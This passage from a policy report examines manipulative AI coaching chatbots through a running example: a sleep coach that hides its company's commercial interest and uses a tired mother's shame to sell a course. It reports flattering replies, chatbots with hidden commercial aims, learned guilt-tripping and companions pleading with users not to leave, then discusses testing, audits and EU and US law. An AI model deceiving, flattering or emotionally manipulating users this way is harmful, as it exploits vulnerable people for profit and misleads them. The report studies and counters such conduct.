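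### Control over memory and sensing

An AI coach could have a page where users can see, correct or delete what it has stored about them. European Union data protection law already gives users the right to see their personal data, to have it erased in many cases, and to stop a company from using it for direct marketing.

In their work on robots, Andriella and colleagues point out that such controls take effort to set, which puts people at a disadvantage if they lack the time, confidence or technical skill to adjust them. This could affect the mother, who is short of time and sleep. In the career study by Jeon and colleagues, people deleted few of the "inner voices" that a model had written for them, even with researchers watching.

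The default settings may therefore matter more than the controls. The app could delete notes about her emotions after 30 days unless she asked it to keep them. Its advice might then get worse, because it would no longer have a record of how hard her evenings are. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping the practical conclusion ("avoid difficult subjects after nine") and deleting the reason.

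A genuine no-sensing mode would stop the wristband from sending the user's heart rate to the coach, which goes further than a promise to ignore the data. The coach would otherwise work as before, so users could keep their pulse private without giving up good advice. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the sensing version also had extra instructions to adapt its tone, so an off switch should remove those instructions as well as the data. Users would also need an indicator that shows whether sensing is on and that the coaching company doesn't control, such as one built into the phone's operating system.

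### Asking before agreeing

Developers could use instructions or training examples to make an AI coach ask questions before giving its opinion. When the mother says she shouted at her son over a lost shoe, the coach could first ask what happened just before and how he reacted. This might help because the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to address the other person's point of view, and a question about the son would bring his into the conversation.

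Those experiments didn't test a chatbot that asked questions first. Questions can also flatter or sell, as in "Don't you think you deserve better mornings?" And if users rate immediate approval higher, training on those ratings would gradually stop the chatbot from asking questions first. A developer could ask users for a rating a week later, when they know whether the apology or the earlier bedtime helped. Training on the later ratings would at least reward something closer to what the user wanted, although people may misjudge what helped them.

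### Testing for manipulation before release

A company could test a coach the way researchers tested the chatbots with hidden aims. It would randomly assign volunteers to the version it plans to release or to one without commercial instructions, and compare what they buy and believe afterwards. It would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent in the share of people who buy something. Testing with simulated users would cost less, but language models predicted people's belief shifts only moderately well in the PUPPET study. Simulated tests could therefore help find obvious faults but could not show that a product is safe.

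The largest AI companies differ on whether to treat manipulation as a major risk. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of risks in its own Preparedness Framework that April, saying it would handle it through its rules on model behaviour and customer use. After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI also said it would treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a release.

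DeepMind's threshold concerns models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The stakes are much lower when a model sells a sleep course. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess. According to Massa, Grech and Scicluna, the European Commission and its AI Office gained wider powers to supervise makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These policies cover the underlying model, but a coaching company can take a model that has passed every test and instruct it, in one sentence, to recommend the course. The company therefore needs to test its own product too.

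Tests before release can miss harm that builds up slowly, so Pi and colleagues recommend judging systems by their observable effects on behaviour and wellbeing, and following users over time with measurements, observation and interviews. They have not tried these recommendations on a product.

One practical option is for a company to keep a random tenth of users on a version without promotions for a year, then compare how the two groups sleep, how much they spend and how many leave. Online companies already run such experiments to find out what raises revenue, so the main change would be to also measure the outcomes users wanted.

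### Outside audits

An outside auditor could read the instructions that users never see, the list of products the coach may recommend, the payments attached to them, and the measures the company rewards in training. This would expose a deliberate aim such as "recommend our evening course". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr proposed audits of this kind to ensure that disclosures of intent are truthful.

An auditor who read only the model's instructions would miss an aim it had picked up in training, so the auditor would also need to test its behaviour. Suppose an independent model and the company's AI coach have the same courses to choose from, and the independent model recommends the company's course in 20 out of 100 test conversations while the coach recommends it in 60. The company would then have to explain the difference, whether or not anyone had planned it. The auditor should also check which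 version is running, since a company could submit a harmless version and deploy another.

Conversations with a coach are private, and an audit could expose the mother's messages about her children to another stranger. Auditors could do most of their work with invented customers, as mystery shoppers do. Where they needed real logs, they could work on the company's own computers, search only conversations from users who had agreed, and take away counts instead of text. Invented customers would miss some tactics, particularly those a coach uses only after months of use. The experiments covered here did not test whether audits reduce manipulation.

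### Which laws would catch the third reply?

In its third reply to the mother about her bad night, the coach hid the fact that the company earns money from the course and used her shame to sell it. The table shows how the main European and American rules would probably apply to each fault if she were an adult living where those rules apply. These are interpretations of the rules, not court rulings.

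| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Hidden commercial interest | Use of her shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | No | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Yes | Possibly |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Yes | Probably |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
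| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Yes | Possibly |

The older consumer laws would do more for her here than the newer laws written for AI.

### The AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and requires only that the system materially distort the person's behaviour. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

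The third reply is deceptive and may well have changed the mother's decision, so the main obstacle is the harm threshold. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists financial and psychological harm among the kinds that count, but spending $60 on a course that might work is hardly significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not cover her case either, because its list of vulnerabilities does not include tiredness or shame. It would cover an assistant that steered someone in severe poverty towards payday loans.

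Under Article 5, hidden influence can be lawful if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission considers such harm unlikely from companions designed to make users more engaged without manipulation or deception, and from systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. In the terms of El-Sayed and colleagues, Article 5 mainly addresses outcome harm.

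How Article 5 treats unplanned manipulation is less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without an intention to manipulate, so it could cover a model that learned during training to use guilt. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines may, under certain conditions, exclude behaviour that is only incidentally manipulative.

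Article 50's general transparency rule is that people must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The British experiment on intent disclosure showed that labelling a system as AI does not measurably reduce persuasion. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed only parts of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

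Businesses that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice. The company would therefore have to notify the mother if its coach detected shame in her voice, but not if it detected shame in her typed messages. The notice would not have to include whether the company uses her emotions to sell.

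### European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits the third reply better because it covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. A trader misleads by omission if it doesn't identify its commercial intent, that intent isn't apparent from the context, and the average consumer is likely to make a different decision as a result. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so the price of the course doesn't matter.

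The argument that everyone knows apps sell things is a poor defence of a message that presents the company's course as something the coach would want "for anyone I cared about". It would be a reasonable defence of the second reply, even without its disclosure, if the coach had simply listed the course under the company's name.

The directive also bans aggressive practices, including exploiting a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A month of broken sleep might qualify, but a court could decide that it isn't grave enough because many parents live with worse.

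On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the substance of the existing rules carries over. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. The new rules would apply only a year after entering into force.

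The proposal's Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A chatbot's wording seems to be part of the interface, since the conversation is all the user sees, although a court might have to confirm this. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that a leaked draft listed ten banned designs, including presenting it as wrong to refuse an offer and repeatedly pressing people to change a decision. A chatbot message such as "The calm mother you described wouldn't leave it another night" comes close to presenting refusal as wrong.

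The section on targeted advertising is weaker. Article 12 would ban advertising that profiles people using specially protected data, such as health data. The mother's sleep problem might count as health data, but her guilt about shouting probably wouldn't. In 2025 the Commission consulted on a wider problem, personalised targeting that exploits people's vulnerabilities (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*, 2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on such advertising, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits it. Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) accused the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros".

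Two details of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would matter for AI companions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a transactional decision. A companion that claims it will suffer if the user leaves could therefore break the rules without selling anything. The proposal would also recognise that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Sibony and colleagues welcome both changes but leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough when AI agents are involved.

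The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, deals with attachment more directly. It would require providers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Because it is designed for children, it would help the mother only if minors could also use her coach and the company changed it for everyone.

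### American law

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions mainly address suicide risk and users who mistake a chatbot for a person. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human, and adds protections for minors such as regular reminders to take a break. Neither law requires companies to disclose that they earn money from a companion's recommendation, and a sleep coach might not count as a companion.

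SB 243 lets injured users sue. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, considers this important because users don't have to wait for a regulator to act. However, they can sue only over breaches of the duties in the law, so the mother couldn't use SB 243 to recover the price of the course.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could act against the third reply under a much older law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. An omission counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and a seller's interest in a recommendation usually matters. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* quotes Michael Atleson, an FTC attorney who warned in a 2023 post that companies were interested in AI tools because the tools tap into "unearned human trust". Atleson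 also acknowledged in the post that many concerns about these tools fall outside the FTC's authority.

In September 2025 the US FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, use personal information and test for harm. The orders were not a finding that any company had broken the law. Italy's data protection authority has fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks.

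### How could anyone prove harm?

The mother would find it hard to prove that the coach had manipulated her. In the example used earlier to explain percentage points, 30 out of 100 people bought the course after the third reply and 18 after the second. If the third reply put nobody off, 18 of the 30 buyers would also have bought it after the second. Nobody can tell which 18, and every buyer may believe that the decision was their own.

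Comparing the groups still shows that the reply led to 12 extra course sales. Regulators could therefore rely on experiments where individual testimony fails. Pi and colleagues describe behavioural experiments that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used to study how default settings on Apple's and Google's products shape people's choices. A regulator could run a similar test on an AI coach, or demand the results of the company's own tests.

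A manipulative message can cause a large total loss while harming each person only slightly, and experiments don't solve this problem. If 100,000 people each spend $60 because of such a message, they lose $6 million together. American law can treat a small injury to many people as substantial, but significant harm to a person is harder to show in such a case under Article 5 of the AI Act. This is another reason why consumer law is better suited than Article 5 to covert marketing.

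Emotional dependence is harder to measure than a purchase. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that may appear only over time. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by banning specific conduct that an inspector can check for quickly, such as pleading with a user who has said goodbye. But companies may switch to tactics that aren't banned, and in the farewell experiments the most effective tactic was also one of the mildest.

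### Would the rules spoil good coaching?

Rules against emotional influence could also stop an app from working as intended. A coaching app is less useful if it isn't allowed to respond to a user's discouragement, and the chatbot that encouraged people to get screened for bowel cancer was designed to change their minds. Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that create "emotional intimacy", a proposal critics call Orwellian censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. Under such a ban, people who feel supported by a companion chatbot might lose something they value.

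This is a strong objection to banning warmth or personalisation as such, but most of the measures above are narrower. The first reply to the bad night, which used the mother's mood and her goal, would remain legal under every rule in the table, and so would the second, which sold the same course openly. A company would lose only the extra sales that depended on hiding its interest or exploiting her shame.

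A trial with 2,200 volunteers is a minor expense for OpenAI but could be too expensive for a small company whose coach only helps people sleep. Lawmakers could base the requirements on what an app does. An app that earns nothing from its recommendations would need a simple declaration and occasional checks, while one that sells through a coach with a long memory would need trials and audits. A small company could then avoid much of the cost by not letting its coach sell anything.
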